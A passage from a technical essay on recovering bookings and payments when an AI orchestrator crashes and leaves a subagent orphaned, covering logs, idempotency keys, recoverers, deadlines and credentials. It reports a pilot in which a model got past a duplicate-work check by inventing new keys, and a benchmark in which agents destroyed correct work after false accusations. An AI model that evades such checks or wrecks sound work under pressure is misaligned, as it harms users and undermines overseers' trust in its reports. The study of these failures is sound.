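Writing a durable record before each step adds little delay compared with the time an agent takes to make a booking. In Arslan's test with a real model on a lending workflow, the Janus software, which keeps such a record, added a median of 136 to 162 milliseconds to a completed four-step job. Arslan also killed the coordinator at every transition in a set of test jobs, 144 times in one setup and 81 times in another, and each job reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. This is good evidence that the record survives a crash, but a duplicate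 booking is still possible because Janus may deliver a request twice and its MCP connection doesn't pass the idempotency key to the tool.

### Registering the compensation before or after the step

Under this write order, the cancellation is recorded with the intention, before the booking exists. Some developers instead register it after the step succeeds. Temporal, which makes workflow software, discusses both approaches in its *Saga Pattern* guide and recommends registering first when in doubt.

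Registering a compensation only after the action risks losing it in a crash. If the airline issues the ticket and the software crashes before registering the cancellation, the recovery program won't cancel the 900-euro flight. Registering beforehand risks compensating for something that never happened. This is often harmless, since cancelling a non-existent booking should fail. But if an agent registers "refund the customer 80 euros" before charging the customer's card, the charge fails, and the recovery program runs the refund anyway, the customer receives money they never paid. In their catalogue of side-effect failures, Trofimov and Novikov call this an orphaned compensation, and they count it as a violation even if the program guesses correctly that the action happened.

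Garcia-Molina and Salem's proposal for running sagas on an existing database avoids both errors by storing the name of the compensating program in the same transaction as the step. If the step fails to commit, the entry disappears too. An airline's booking and a company's log can't share a transaction, so one of the two risks remains.

An unnecessary entry is easier to handle than a missing one, because whoever recovers the job can check whether the booking exists before cancelling it. Under Temporal's guide, compensations should do nothing if the original step never ran. A company can do this in its own code by looking up the booking first, but it can't change how the airline's cancellation service behaves. The record should therefore list the compensation as prepared, to be run only if the booking exists, and leave the decision to run it until someone has found out whether it does.

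The cancellation requires the airline's booking reference, which doesn't exist until the airline has made the booking. The company can get around this by recording a reference of its own before sending it with the request. If the airline doesn't accept one, the record needs enough other detail to find the booking, such as the traveller's name, the flight number and the time of the request.

### A complete record for the flight

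Here is a full record for the flight in the client visit, with invented details. Before it sends the request, the software writes everything except the airline's reference and confirmation.

| Field | Entry | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Client visit 417, planned by orchestrator run 88 | Nobody can connect the booking to a job |
| Step | Flight, step 2 of 5 in the plan stored under job 417 | The recoverer thinks the job is finished |
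| Request | Flight number, date, traveller and price, exactly as sent | A retry asks for something slightly different |
| Idempotency key | 417-flight-1, which the airline remembers for 24 hours | A retry buys a second ticket |
| Provider reference | K7QX2M, confirmed at 13:52 | The recoverer cancels the wrong booking |
| Compensating action | Call `cancel_booking` with reference K7QX2M, refund to the original card | The recoverer has to guess how to undo the step |
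| Refund terms | 700 of 900 euros until 9 December, 09:00 Central European Time | The recoverer cancels too late |
| Dependencies | Travel dates from the calendar entry; the visa application and the itinerary quote this flight | The recoverer cancels a flight that another step relies on |
| Purpose | The traveller has to reach a meeting at 15:00 on 10 December; any flight landing by 13:00 will do | The recoverer rebooks a flight that arrives too late, or keeps one for a cancelled meeting |
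| On behalf of | Sales department; its manager approved up to 2,000 euros | The recoverer can't find anyone entitled to decide |
| Recoverer | The travel coordinator program, then the travel desk | Everybody waits for somebody else, or two parties act at once |

The idempotency key needs the most care because a model that repeats a request may make up a new key, as happened in the simulated bank transfers. In the pilot with the wrapper, the software detected three attempts to repeat completed work, and each time the model got past the check by making up a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon, a study of crashed agents in which 29 of 66 recoveries used regenerated keys.

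Deriving the key from the content of the request instead would give identical requests the same key, even when the repeat is intentional. Trofimov and Novikov tested this on 30 recorded recoveries that had done harm. Content-based keys would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of them. But they would also have matched legitimate writes in 30 recorded episodes, such as when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again. Similarly, if the company cancelled the flight and later wanted to book it again, the airline would treat the new request as a copy of the old one.

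Mraz and colleagues derive the key from the task's identifier, which avoids both problems. In the example, 417-flight-1 stands for the first ticket the job is meant to buy, however many times someone sends the request. A deliberate second purchase would be 417-flight-2. Because agents start subagents, Mraz and colleagues also want these identifiers to nest, so that someone can abort a subagent's part of the job without aborting the rest.

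All this depends on the provider accepting keys. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured the difference this makes in tests with injected faults. Making keys available on every write cut the duplicate rate from 61% to 9% when a request timed out and took effect late, and from 74% to 7% when a request was redelivered. When software attached the keys automatically, redelivered requests caused no duplicates.

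The record should also include the key's expiry, because providers keep keys for only a limited time. The default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours. A recoverer who finds the flight record two days later and resends the request with the right key could still buy a second ticket.

The recoverer has to follow the dependencies in both directions. The visa application includes the flight details, so anyone who changes the flight has to check the application. The flight date came from a calendar entry, and if that entry was wrong, the recoverer needs to find everything the agent booked because of it. The traceability that Ding and colleagues ask for would help the recoverer find these links, but it is of little use without a way to act on them. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any rollback mechanism.

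The purpose is the one field that only the planner can supply. The airline can look up the booking reference and the refund terms, but it doesn't know about the meeting. Without the purpose, whoever takes over the job can cancel the flight correctly but can't judge whether it should be cancelled, and may finish the job by booking a car for a trip that has become pointless.

### Where the record has to be

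A record kept only in the orchestrator's or subagent's context is lost when that agent ends. A file on the machine that runs them survives a restart, but not the permanent loss of the machine. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore put each agent's log on a remote service, where a standby machine can read it and take over. In one of their tests, an agent was computing checksums for a large set of files, and its successor used the log to continue without redoing any work. Recovering a half-booked trip is harder, because the successor in the test could inspect its environment freely, while an airline's interface allows only certain queries.

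A second copy of the log helps only if it is up to date. Garcia-Molina and Salem assumed that the database kept its log in duplicate. In a test of Janus, Arslan killed the main process while a second process on the same computer was copying its log, and found that one acknowledged write in 40 was missing from the copy. The newest entries are the most likely to be missing, and they matter most after a crash because they concern the request that was in progress. For a payment or another step that is hard to undo, the software should not send the request until the intention is recorded in the second copy.

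The subagent should be able to add log entries but not change or delete old ones, or a confused agent could erase the evidence of its own bookings. In LogAct, each component may add only certain types of entry. Joshi's harness also allows only one writer per log, because two programs that append to the same file can corrupt the history. This restriction complicates recovery, because an orphaned subagent may still be writing when the recoverer starts.

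The recovery program and the person who takes over if it fails must both be able to read the record without the orchestrator's account. Because both can read it, the record should name the account that paid for the flight but not contain its password. Large items such as the itinerary can be stored elsewhere and linked from the record, which Temporal recommends for staying within its size limits. A link to a file in the subagent's temporary workspace stops working once that workspace is gone.

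### What the subagent hands over

Subagents normally report back with a summary such as "Hotel and flight booked, visa in progress, car and email still to do." That may be enough for an orchestrator that remembers the details, but someone without them can't use the summary to cancel anything. The phrase "in progress" also doesn't show that nobody knows whether the visa service took the money.

Even summaries that a harness makes for the agent's own use lose this kind of detail. Joshi found that they could omit a decision the user made by clicking an option, because the harness stored it as a tool result, and that they reduced attachments to the word "[image]". Joshi's remedy is for the harness to copy the user's own words and its measured facts from their sources instead of using the model's paraphrase. For the client visit, the references, amounts and deadlines should likewise come from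 the log.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on their work at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source. They say a handover between agents should contain the goal, the constraints, the resources the job may touch, the observations already made, references the next agent can look up, and the questions still open. They add that an agent's own account isn't enough to certify that the work is complete. For the subagent, the open question is whether the visa payment went through. It should hand over the time of the request, the key it used, the error it received and any checks it has made since, and mark the outcome as unknown.

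The subagent should also record what was there before it started. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. Of 143 such cases with a clear result, 30 led to a harmful recovery, or an estimated 24.6% after correcting for how the cases were sampled. Twenty of the 30 duplicated something. The other ten made wrong new changes or deleted things, and in three of them the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user already had before the run. These agents could still consult their own conversations, whereas someone taking over with a one-line summary has less to go on. If the traveller already holds another ticket with the same airline, that person needs a list of what the job created to know which ticket to cancel.

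A crashed subagent can't write a handover, so the software has to build one up during the run. An orphaned subagent that is still running can add what it knows, as long as it writes to the shared record and doesn't just send its report to an orchestrator that will never read it.

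## Who starts the recovery when the planner is gone

If only the orchestrator was going to read the record of the client visit, a complete record can sit unread in storage until the hotel's 20:00 cancellation deadline passes.

In a hierarchy of agents, the instruction to clean up normally comes through the parent. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) describes agents that choose from a library of prewritten plans. Each plan can have its own clean-up method, and a parent waits for its children to finish theirs before running its own. For example, an assistant program is helping an employee, Alice, submit a conference paper. It has reserved a paper number and asked her manager for clearance when Alice finds that she can't attend and aborts the task. The assistant first withdraws the clearance request, which belongs to a subtask, and then cancels the paper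 number.

Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish a failure, which starts in a subtask and moves up, from an abort, which starts at the top and moves down. An orphaned subagent has no orchestrator to send it an abort or read its failure report. Something else has to start the recovery, and there are six candidates.

### A coordinator separate from the planner

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 design, the coordinator starts recovery when the database restarts after a crash. Each saga writes one log entry when it begins and another when it ends. The coordinator looks for sagas that have no end entry and undoes each one, starting with the last committed step not already undone. Compensations also write log entries, so after a second crash the coordinator can continue where it stopped.

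A restart triggers this recovery. When a subagent is orphaned, the orchestrator may have died while the coordinator kept running, so there is no restart. Garcia-Molina and Salem faced this problem in their version for existing databases, where the database might kill a saga's process, for example after a deadlock, without telling the recovery program. Their solution was to have the recovery program scan the table of active sagas at intervals. They also warned that after a crash the program must not interfere with sagas that have only just started. A scan alone can't show whether an entry without an end belongs to a dead saga or one that is still working.

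Durable workflow engines do something similar for ordinary programs. In Temporal, a central service keeps a history of each job, called a workflow, and separate machines called workers run the developer's code. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through a crash. If a worker takes a piece of the workflow and doesn't report back within ten seconds, the service offers it to another worker. The new worker reruns the program from the first line with the original input but takes the results of completed calls from the history, much as *AgentRewind* does for an agent.

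For the client visit, the engine would read the hotel and flight confirmations from the history. The visa payment would appear as started but not completed, and the engine's automatic retry might send it again. Resending is safe only if the visa service recognizes the idempotency key.

Replay also requires the program to take the same path each time. In the walkthrough's example, a report generator draws the random number 84 and waits four hours. During replay it draws 14 and skips the wait, so its commands no longer match the history and the replay can't continue. A language model that planned inside the workflow code would cause the same problem. Developers therefore treat each model call as an outside call, so replay returns the recorded answer.

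By default, Temporal treats such a mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying. The workflow stays open but makes no progress, and Temporal's *Detecting Workflow failures* describes finding workflows in this state as a common troubleshooting issue. A coordinator can therefore need outside intervention even while it is running.

Whether the compensations run depends on how the workflow stopped.

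| Event | What happens to the workflow code | Do the compensations run? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker dies | Another worker replays it and carries on | Only if the job fails later or someone cancels it |
| Someone cancels the workflow | It receives the request and can respond | Yes, if the developer wrote them and protected them from the cancellation |
| Someone terminates the workflow | It gets no chance to respond | No |
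| The workflow's overall time limit expires | It gets no chance to respond | No |
| Someone resets the workflow to an earlier point | A new execution starts from that point | No, and the new execution may repeat later steps |

Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes termination as the fallback for a workflow that can't respond to a cancellation. Cancellation and termination both leave an entry that shows who asked for the stop and why. A recoverer can use this entry to decide what to do next, since a job that a manager stopped on purpose probably needs undoing, while one that ran into a software bug may need finishing.

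A cancelled section of code can't start new outside calls, so any compensation it tries to start fails immediately. Temporal advises running compensations in a separate section that the cancellation can't interrupt. A cancellation reaches an outside call already in progress only if the code making the call regularly reports that it is still running. Otherwise, the call runs to completion.

Termination doesn't stop calls in progress either. According to an answer on Temporal's forum, under *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow*, the server doesn't notify the workers, and tasks already running continue. If someone terminates the client-visit workflow at 14:00, the visa payment may still go through a minute later.

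Another forum answer, under *Recommended way for running cleanup activity on workflow timeout*, describes the overall time limit as termination on a timer. If a developer set one for every workflow to catch abandoned jobs, the client visit's workflow would end at the limit with the hotel and the flight still booked. A timer inside the workflow code can start the compensations instead.

A coordinator can also work with a plan that a language model improvises. In an example from Restate, another durable engine, a model books a trip. Each booking tool adds its cancellation to a list just before making the booking, so the list matches whatever path the model takes. If a tool reports an error that retrying won't fix, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order. Only an error starts this rollback, so if the model has booked only the hotel when it reaches the example's ten-step limit, the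 program ends normally and the booking stands. The developer would have to add a check that the trip is complete.

### A replacement orchestrator

A coordinator can repeat a stored request or run a stored cancellation, but it can't work out what to do when neither is suitable. A new orchestrator can read the record, including the purpose of the trip, and make another plan, such as looking for a train if there are no hire cars left.

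Agent researchers proposed something similar in the 2000s. Developers would specify the result a compensation should achieve, and the agent would choose the actions when the failure happened. The researchers also wanted to keep failure handling separate from the agent's normal logic, with its own protocols for tasks one agent had delegated to another. For the hotel, the stored goal might be "release the room at the lowest cost". If the booking website is down at 19:30, a replacement orchestrator with that goal can write to the hotel, whereas a program with one fixed cancellation call can only retry it.

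A coordinator or some other supervising program still has to start the replacement orchestrator. The replacement may crash for the same reason as the first one, for instance because the job's documents are too long for the model, so the supervisor should limit the number of attempts.

A replacement orchestrator may also restart from the wrong place. Suppose the original chose a travel date and then started a subagent, which booked the hotel and flight for that date. If the replacement restarts from a checkpoint before that choice, it may pick another date, and the bookings will no longer fit the plan. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe this problem for sagas with parallel processes. When a parent has to go back to a point before it started a child, the child's save-points become useless. Their coordinator therefore has to log when each process starts another. A replacement orchestrator needs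 the same information about subagents, and it should take the date from the record.

### The job one level up

The orchestrator may itself have been doing part of a larger job. For example, a sales agent preparing a contract negotiation might have delegated the client visit to it. The sales agent is more likely than the travel software to have received notice that the client postponed the meeting, but it may not have the booking references.

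The 1987 sagas had only two levels, the saga and its transactions. *Modeling Long-Running Activities as Nested Sagas* (Garcia-Molina, Gawlick and colleagues, 1991) extended the idea to sagas inside other sagas. BPEL, a business-process language introduced in OASIS's *Web Services Business Process Execution Language Version 2.0*, similarly divides a process into nested scopes. A scope can have a compensation handler, which is code for undoing that scope's work.

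An enclosing scope can call the compensation handler of an inner scope only if the inner scope completed successfully. Sybase's *CompensateScope activity* adds that the call has to come from code already handling a fault, a termination or another compensation. In the client visit, the hotel and flight bookings completed but the visit as a whole didn't, so the sales job can't compensate the visit. The visit's own fault or termination handler has to call the handlers for the flight and the hotel. If it exits without calling them, the rest of the process can no longer reach them.

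This works in BPEL because a separate engine runs the handlers. If the instructions for undoing the visit are only in the orchestrator's context, the sales agent has nothing to call.

Long Running Actions, a specification for Java services from Eclipse MicroProfile (2019), also allows nesting. Each service registers a compensation with a coordinator, which calls the compensation if the action fails. An inner action can finish before the outer one, but its services must be able to undo their work until the outer action closes. The hotel can't promise that. If the negotiation takes a week to prepare, the agreed cancellation terms will expire long before the outer job ends. The sales agent therefore has to decide about the trip by 20:00 or accept that it may have to pay for the room.

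The sales agent also has to notice that something is wrong. If it waits indefinitely for the orchestrator's result, it won't start recovery. If the two agents ran in the same process, the crash probably stopped both.

### The orphaned subagent itself

The subagent has the most direct information about its own work, including the bookings it made and the visa request that timed out. But it may have no information about other subagents, or about whether the company still wants the trip.

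Temporal has an explicit rule for a similar case, a child workflow whose parent has closed. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three settings:

- Terminate, the default, stops the child by force.
- Request Cancel asks the child to stop, so its clean-up code can run.
- Abandon leaves the child running.

The close policy applies whatever the reason the parent closed, according to a forum answer under *Parent and child workflow close policy*. If the worker running the parent dies, the parent stays open, so the policy doesn't apply and another worker can continue the orchestrator's job. But if the parent's overall time limit expires, the default setting stops the subagent and leaves the hotel and flight booked. Request Cancel would let the subagent cancel both. With Abandon, it would still book the car and email the client, which is helpful after a crash but harmful if a manager stopped the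 job because the meeting was off.

Outside such an engine, the subagent has to infer that its orchestrator has gone. It can do this by listening for a regular signal from the orchestrator and acting when several are missed. But a network fault can also block the signals, and if both run on the same machine, a crash of that machine stops the subagent too.

Unless someone has named it as the recoverer, the subagent can let the request in progress finish and add the result to the shared record, but it shouldn't start anything new that has side effects. It shouldn't keep working on the job just because nobody has told it to stop.

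### The service provider, through an expiry date

If the subagent takes expiring holds instead of firm bookings, the hotel and the airline can undo the reservations themselves. Designers of web services call this arrangement try-confirm-cancel. Pardon and Pautasso's *Atomic Distributed Transactions* describes a version that needs no extension to HTTP. The customer's software requests a booking and receives a web address where it can look up the time limit, confirm the booking or cancel it. If no confirmation arrives in time, the provider discards the reservation.

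Suppose the hotel and the airline had both offered free 30-minute holds, and the subagent had taken them at 13:48 and 13:52. After the crash at 14:00, the hotel would release the room at 14:18 and the airline would release the seat at 14:22. The company would lose nothing, compared with 260 euros for cancelling the actual bookings.

A hold lapses unless someone confirms it, whereas an ordinary booking stands until someone cancels it. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website on communication between programs, compares a hold to a lease, except that the customer confirms it once instead of renewing it repeatedly.

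The provider can't see why the confirmation is missing, though. If the orchestrator is healthy but waiting for a manager's approval until 14:25, it loses both reservations, and the flight may be full when it tries again. A confirmation lost in transit has the same effect.

Holds also stop protecting the job once the software starts confirming them. If the software confirms the hotel and then crashes, the hold on the seat lapses and the company has a room without a flight. A coordinator should record the decision to confirm before sending the first confirmation, so that it can send the rest after a crash. In this example, it has to finish by 14:18, when the first hold expires. If a provider can refuse to confirm a reservation that it is still holding, the two confirmations carry the same risk as two pivots.

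With Long Running Actions, the coordinator tracks the time limit instead. The developer sets the limit, and in Helidon, a Java framework that implements the specification, the coordinator cancels the action when the limit expires. This works for services that aren't built to let unconfirmed bookings lapse, but the coordinator has to survive. Before a service does any work that it might have to compensate, the system must durably record that the service is taking part. During recovery, the system keeps trying to notify the service until it succeeds, a guarantee that MicroProfile retains in the current release. The specification sets no deadline for this notice, so it could still arrive after 20:00.

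A service can also limit how long it is able to compensate. The coordinator starts cancelling when that limit is reached, so a limit of 20:00 for the hotel would start the cancellation too late. An earlier limit, such as 19:30, leaves half an hour for the request. The coordinator then cancels the whole action, including the flight, even though the flight's 700-euro refund remains available until 9 December.

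A time limit can also trigger compensations for an action that succeeded, as Max Grabert, a developer, pointed out in the specification's discussion group. When the coordinator calls a service's compensation, the request doesn't indicate whether the cause was an error or a timeout, so the service has to make another call to check the status. Grabert asked for the request to include the reason.

### A person

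An employee at the travel desk can phone the hotel, ask the sales department whether the meeting is still on and negotiate a refund that no program offers. Garcia-Molina and Salem also relied on people when a bug made a compensating transaction keep failing. A programmer would fix the bug, and the system would run the transaction again. They called manual intervention inelegant but practical, partly because the waiting saga held no database locks and so didn't delay anyone else.

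The delay matters more for an agent's bookings, because the hotel's deadline will pass whether or not anyone has looked at the problem. Without an alert, the employee may first learn of the problem from a hotel bill or a client asking why nobody came. An alert that contains only "subagent failed" isn't much better, because the employee first has to work out what the subagent was doing.

The six candidates compare as follows.

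| Recoverer | Information it has | What sets it going | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinator | Logged steps, prepared compensations and deadlines | A restart, a timer or a regular scan | It is down or stuck, or it has no suitable stored action |
| Replacement orchestrator | The record, including the purpose if someone saved it | A coordinator or supervising program | It crashes again or makes a plan that conflicts with existing bookings |
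| Job one level up | The wider purpose, but perhaps no booking details | A failure notice or its own timer | It keeps waiting, or stopped in the same crash |
| Orphaned subagent | Its own actions and their results | A cancellation request or a missing signal | It stopped too, or continues an unwanted job |
| Service provider | Its own reservation and the expiry time | The provider's clock | It releases a wanted reservation, or the booking is already final |
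| Person | The record, plus whatever colleagues and providers can explain | An alert, a routine check or a complaint | Nobody is on duty, or the alert comes too late |

### Naming the recoverer and a deadline

All of these triggers need some preparation while the orchestrator is still running. Even a provider's timer helps only if the agent chose a booking that expires. Before starting the subagent, the orchestrator should therefore name a recoverer and a deadline and save both in the shared record.

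The orchestrator should save the entry before starting the subagent, for the same reason that order matters when registering a compensation. If it starts the subagent first and crashes before saving the entry, nothing is monitoring the subagent. When the entry is saved first, a crash before the subagent starts leaves a job with no side effects, which the recoverer finds and closes.

The entry needs a deadline because the coordinator can't otherwise tell an abandoned job from a slow one. It also needs to name who is responsible for recovery, or everyone may leave the problem to someone else, or several parties may try to solve it at once.

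To set the deadline, let H be the time by which a healthy run should have finished. Let X be the latest time at which the backup recoverer can still complete a useful recovery. If the first recoverer needs time a and the backup needs time b, the deadline D should satisfy:

H ≤ D ≤ X − b − a

In the client visit, the travel coordinator program goes first and the travel desk is its backup. Suppose the subagent started at 13:45 and such jobs rarely take more than 45 minutes, which makes H 14:30. The hotel accepts cancellations until 20:00, but the desk closes at 18:00, so X is 18:00. The program needs half an hour and the desk needs an hour, so the deadline should fall between 14:30 and 16:30. The orchestrator might choose 15:00. Counting back only from the hotel's cancellation cutoff would have allowed the program to start as late as 19:30, after the desk had closed, with no backup if the program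 failed.

The orchestrator disappears at 14:00. The subagent records the outcome of the visa payment as unknown and stops. At 15:00 the coordinator finds no end entry for job 417 and takes over. It first checks the job's state, because a missed deadline means only that something may be wrong. If the coordinator hasn't settled the job by 15:30, it passes the record to the travel desk, which then has two and a half hours before it closes.

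The coordinator might also be down at 15:00, so the desk needs an alert that doesn't depend on it. The orchestrator can use a separate system to schedule a message to the desk for 16:00, and the coordinator cancels the message once it has settled the job. If the coordinator doesn't cancel it, the message goes out and the desk can step in.

If the subagent starts as late as 17:30, a healthy run may last until 18:15, after the desk has closed, so no deadline satisfies the formula. The orchestrator detects this before it books anything. It can then wait until morning, use holds that expire, or name someone on duty in the evening.

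The deadline may also have to change during the run. If the subagent picks a hotel that accepts cancellations only until 16:00, X becomes 16:00 and the latest possible deadline becomes 14:30. The software that records the booking's terms should calculate this before it sends the request, then either move the deadline earlier or refuse the booking.

Naming a recoverer doesn't give it the right to cancel anything, so the orchestrator should also check that its choice has the necessary permissions.

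### If the orchestrator comes back

A timer can detect that the orchestrator has gone silent, but the orchestrator may only have lost its network connection. Suppose it reconnects at 15:05, while the coordinator is cancelling the flight. It still has its old plan, so it reserves the car and emails the client an itinerary for a flight that is no longer booked. Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because the orchestrator and the coordinator are sending different requests.

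A process must claim the job in the shared record before it starts the recovery. The record can hold a number that starts at 1 under the original orchestrator and goes up with each change of control. To take over, the coordinator changes the number to 2 in a single operation that succeeds only if the number is still 1. If a replacement orchestrator tries to claim the job at the same moment, only one of them succeeds.

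The software that sends requests to outside services must then check the number on each request. When the old orchestrator requests a hire car using number 1, the software rejects the request. The orchestrator should then stop and read the record. It may add useful information, such as a change of meeting time, but it shouldn't claim the job back just because its own plan is unfinished. The check works only if the orchestrator has no other way to send the request, such as a separate email account.

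The number can't stop requests that have already been sent. The visa payment may still succeed after the coordinator takes over, just as a running task can outlast a terminated workflow. The coordinator has to check for such late results, including a reservation that arrives after the request to cancel it. Both parties should also use the same stored key for the same action, in case both send a cancellation for the flight.

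People have to follow the same procedure. An employee who phones the hotel bypasses the software that checks the number, so they need to claim the job in the record before calling.

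## Permission to undo, and who bears the cost

When the travel coordinator takes over job 417 at 15:00, it has the booking references and the deadlines, but its first request will fail if the hotel doesn't accept cancellations from its account.

A compensating action needs separate permission because it can cause harm of its own. A program that can issue refunds can refund the wrong customer. A recoverer with the wrong identifier may delete a colleague's credential instead of the abandoned one. Cancelling the flight gives up a seat that the airline may sell within minutes. The sales manager's approval to spend up to 2,000 euros on a trip doesn't clearly cover paying 260 euros to cancel it.

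The authority also has to be current. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests each side effect against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at the moment the effect becomes final. A cancellation at 19:30 therefore has to pass this test at 19:30, whatever was true when the subagent booked the room. *Cordon* also ties a person's approval to a single object, action, destination and period of time, so approval to book the hotel can't double as approval to cancel it.

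An orchestrator can ask for both approvals before the run. For the client visit, the second approval might be, "The travel coordinator may cancel any booking made under job 417, at a total loss of up to 260 euros, until 09:00 on 9 December."

### Revoking credentials can increase the loss

If an orchestrator stops for no known reason, a cautious administrator will revoke the credentials of every agent it started, because an intruder may be responsible. In the client visit example, revoking them prevents the subagent from booking the car or emailing the client. But the hotel and flight bookings stand, and the subagent can no longer cancel them. If nobody else can either, the hotel's charge may rise from 60 euros to the full 600 at 20:00.

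Leaving the credentials alone is risky too. Ding and colleagues describe access tokens that stay valid after consent ends, and permissions that an agent reuses for a purpose nobody approved. A company can choose among three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the subagent can still do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its full credentials for a limited time | Book, pay, send and cancel | It continues an unwanted job, or an intruder uses its access |
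| It keeps only the right to cancel what it created | Look up and cancel the job's bookings | It cancels something that people still need |
| It loses all rights, and a coordinator can cancel | Add what it knows to the record | The coordinator is down or lacks access, or an intruder takes over its account |

Full credentials are the simplest option to arrange and the only one that lets the subagent finish the job, but the time limit is hard to choose. A fifteen-minute limit leaves enough time to handle a late reply from the visa service but expires long before the hotel's deadline. A six-hour limit covers the deadline but also gives a confused or hijacked subagent six hours with the company's card. With a low spending limit, this arrangement suits jobs that the company will almost certainly want to finish.

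The cancel-only right depends on knowing what the subagent created. The company should get that list from the log, because a confused subagent might identify someone else's booking as its own. The hotel's login may not separate permission to cancel from permission to book, so the company may have to enforce the limit itself. The logging software through which the subagent reaches the hotel can do this by passing on only lookups and cancellations for booking references that appear under job 417. The software should also cap the total cost of cancellations, since cancelling the flight costs 200 euros. The right doesn't help with the visa fee, which is non-refundable and has no confirmed reference.

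With the third arrangement, a fault in the subagent can't do any more damage, but the coordinator's account can cancel the bookings of every job, which makes it a more attractive target. The software can reduce this danger by accepting cancellations only for jobs that the coordinator has claimed. The coordinator also needs its own account. If its rights come from the orchestrator's account, an administrator who revokes that account also disables recovery. Before the run, the coordinator can check its access by looking up an existing booking.

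For the client visit, the third arrangement is the best default, because the record contains the exact cancellation requests and the travel desk can step in until 18:00. That leaves two hours in which only a program can cancel the hotel. The company could cover those hours by giving the subagent a cancel-only right to the hotel booking that takes effect at 19:00 if the booking is still unsettled. The subagent would first have to claim the job, like any other recoverer.

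The right to cancel may have to be part of the original credentials. Ding and colleagues describe an authorization scheme in which the user's stated intent can narrow an agent's credentials during a session but never widen them. Under such a scheme, nobody could add that right after the crash.

No published test shows which arrangement works best. Ding and colleagues found rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and no surveyed work reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information is corrupted, or what resources it takes. They also found no work that measures how well an agent's side effects are undone after its authority has lapsed, as happens when someone revokes a subagent's credentials.

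They say their survey covers selected work rather than the whole field, so it may have missed relevant studies. But they searched specifically for work on rollback, authority and deletion, so the gap is less likely to be due to where they looked.

### Whether the subagent should undo on its own judgment

An orphaned subagent may have the right to cancel, but that doesn't settle whether it should do so without instructions. The argument for cancelling is that waiting can be expensive. Cancelling the hotel costs 60 euros at 19:30 and may cost 600 half an hour later. If the coordinator has failed and the travel desk has closed, the subagent may be the only one able to act in time.

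This argument applies only to actions with a deadline. The airline will refund the same 700 euros until 9 December, so the subagent saves nothing by cancelling the flight tonight and may lose the last seat.

The argument against letting the subagent undo its work is that it may not know enough. It doesn't know why the orchestrator stopped. Even if a manager stopped the job on purpose, a colleague may have taken over the trip and be relying on these bookings. The subagent also may not know what others have been promised. For example, the sales agent may already have given the client the hotel's name so that a driver can collect the traveller there. Finally, the user may still want the trip, and the orchestrator's silence is no evidence either way.

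Wrongly cancelling a booking can be worse than failing to cancel one. If the hotel fills up after the subagent releases the room, the company can't get it back, whereas keeping an unnecessary room costs at most 600 euros.

### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to share a clear scope of autonomy. The scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it has to ask. The agent must stay within that scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope includes a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. An agent that delegates work must ensure its subagents keep to the same scope and obey any later request to stop.

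These rules don't mention orphaned subagents, so applying them to the client visit is an inference. On a strict reading, the subagent may cancel the hotel only if its scope includes cancelling, which a scope can easily leave out. In OpenAI's example, the terms an agent proposes for booking a business trip to London cover flights, a hotel, transfers, a budget of 4,000 dollars and a limit of 24 hours, but not cancellations. Even if the subagent's scope includes cancelling, it can't cancel at 19:30 if its timer ran out at 15:00.

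The same document also supports acting. When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimize the irreversible costs of a misunderstanding, which could include a missed cancellation deadline. But the rule on scope has no exceptions. Both rules are at OpenAI's highest level of authority, and when two principles at that level conflict, the model should default to inaction. The subagent would therefore leave the hotel booking alone.

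OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a model that fills in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the world. Choosing between two suitable rooms is one such detail, but giving up the room probably isn't. That last point is again an inference.

The *Model Spec* gives more help on preparation. Before taking an irreversible action, the agent should plan for a crash or a request to stop, for example by backing up data, trying a dry run, or recording what it has done and how to reverse it. It should also prefer actions it can reverse itself to ones the user would have to reverse. This preference helps the company less if the agent's credentials expire when the orchestrator stops, because the agent can then no longer reverse its actions.

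The wording of these rules dates from October 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document. It published an update on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and honesty about capabilities, and a few unspecified small ones, but none on scope or side effects.

### Agents told that their correct work was wrong

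An orphaned subagent may also receive a bad reason to undo its work, such as a message from a colleague who wrongly thinks it booked the wrong hotel. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to such false accusations. Its benchmark has 365 tasks, and in every scored run the work was correct before the accusation arrived. In some tasks the agent had just done the work itself, while in others it took over earlier work with saved evidence, much as a recoverer does.

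The agent could find evidence that supported the work, but it couldn't reach the system holding the facts that would disprove the accusation. The accusation included no remedy. The right response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting for a fault and asks the agent to deal with it. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would cut off secure access to the site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognized this and removed the setting anyway. Mao and colleagues measured the damage by replaying 60 secure connections, which all succeeded with the setting in place and all failed without it.

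Across 14 models run in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had cited evidence supporting the work before damaging it. So an agent may still cancel a correct booking under pressure, even after citing evidence that the booking is right.

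Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different agent programs:

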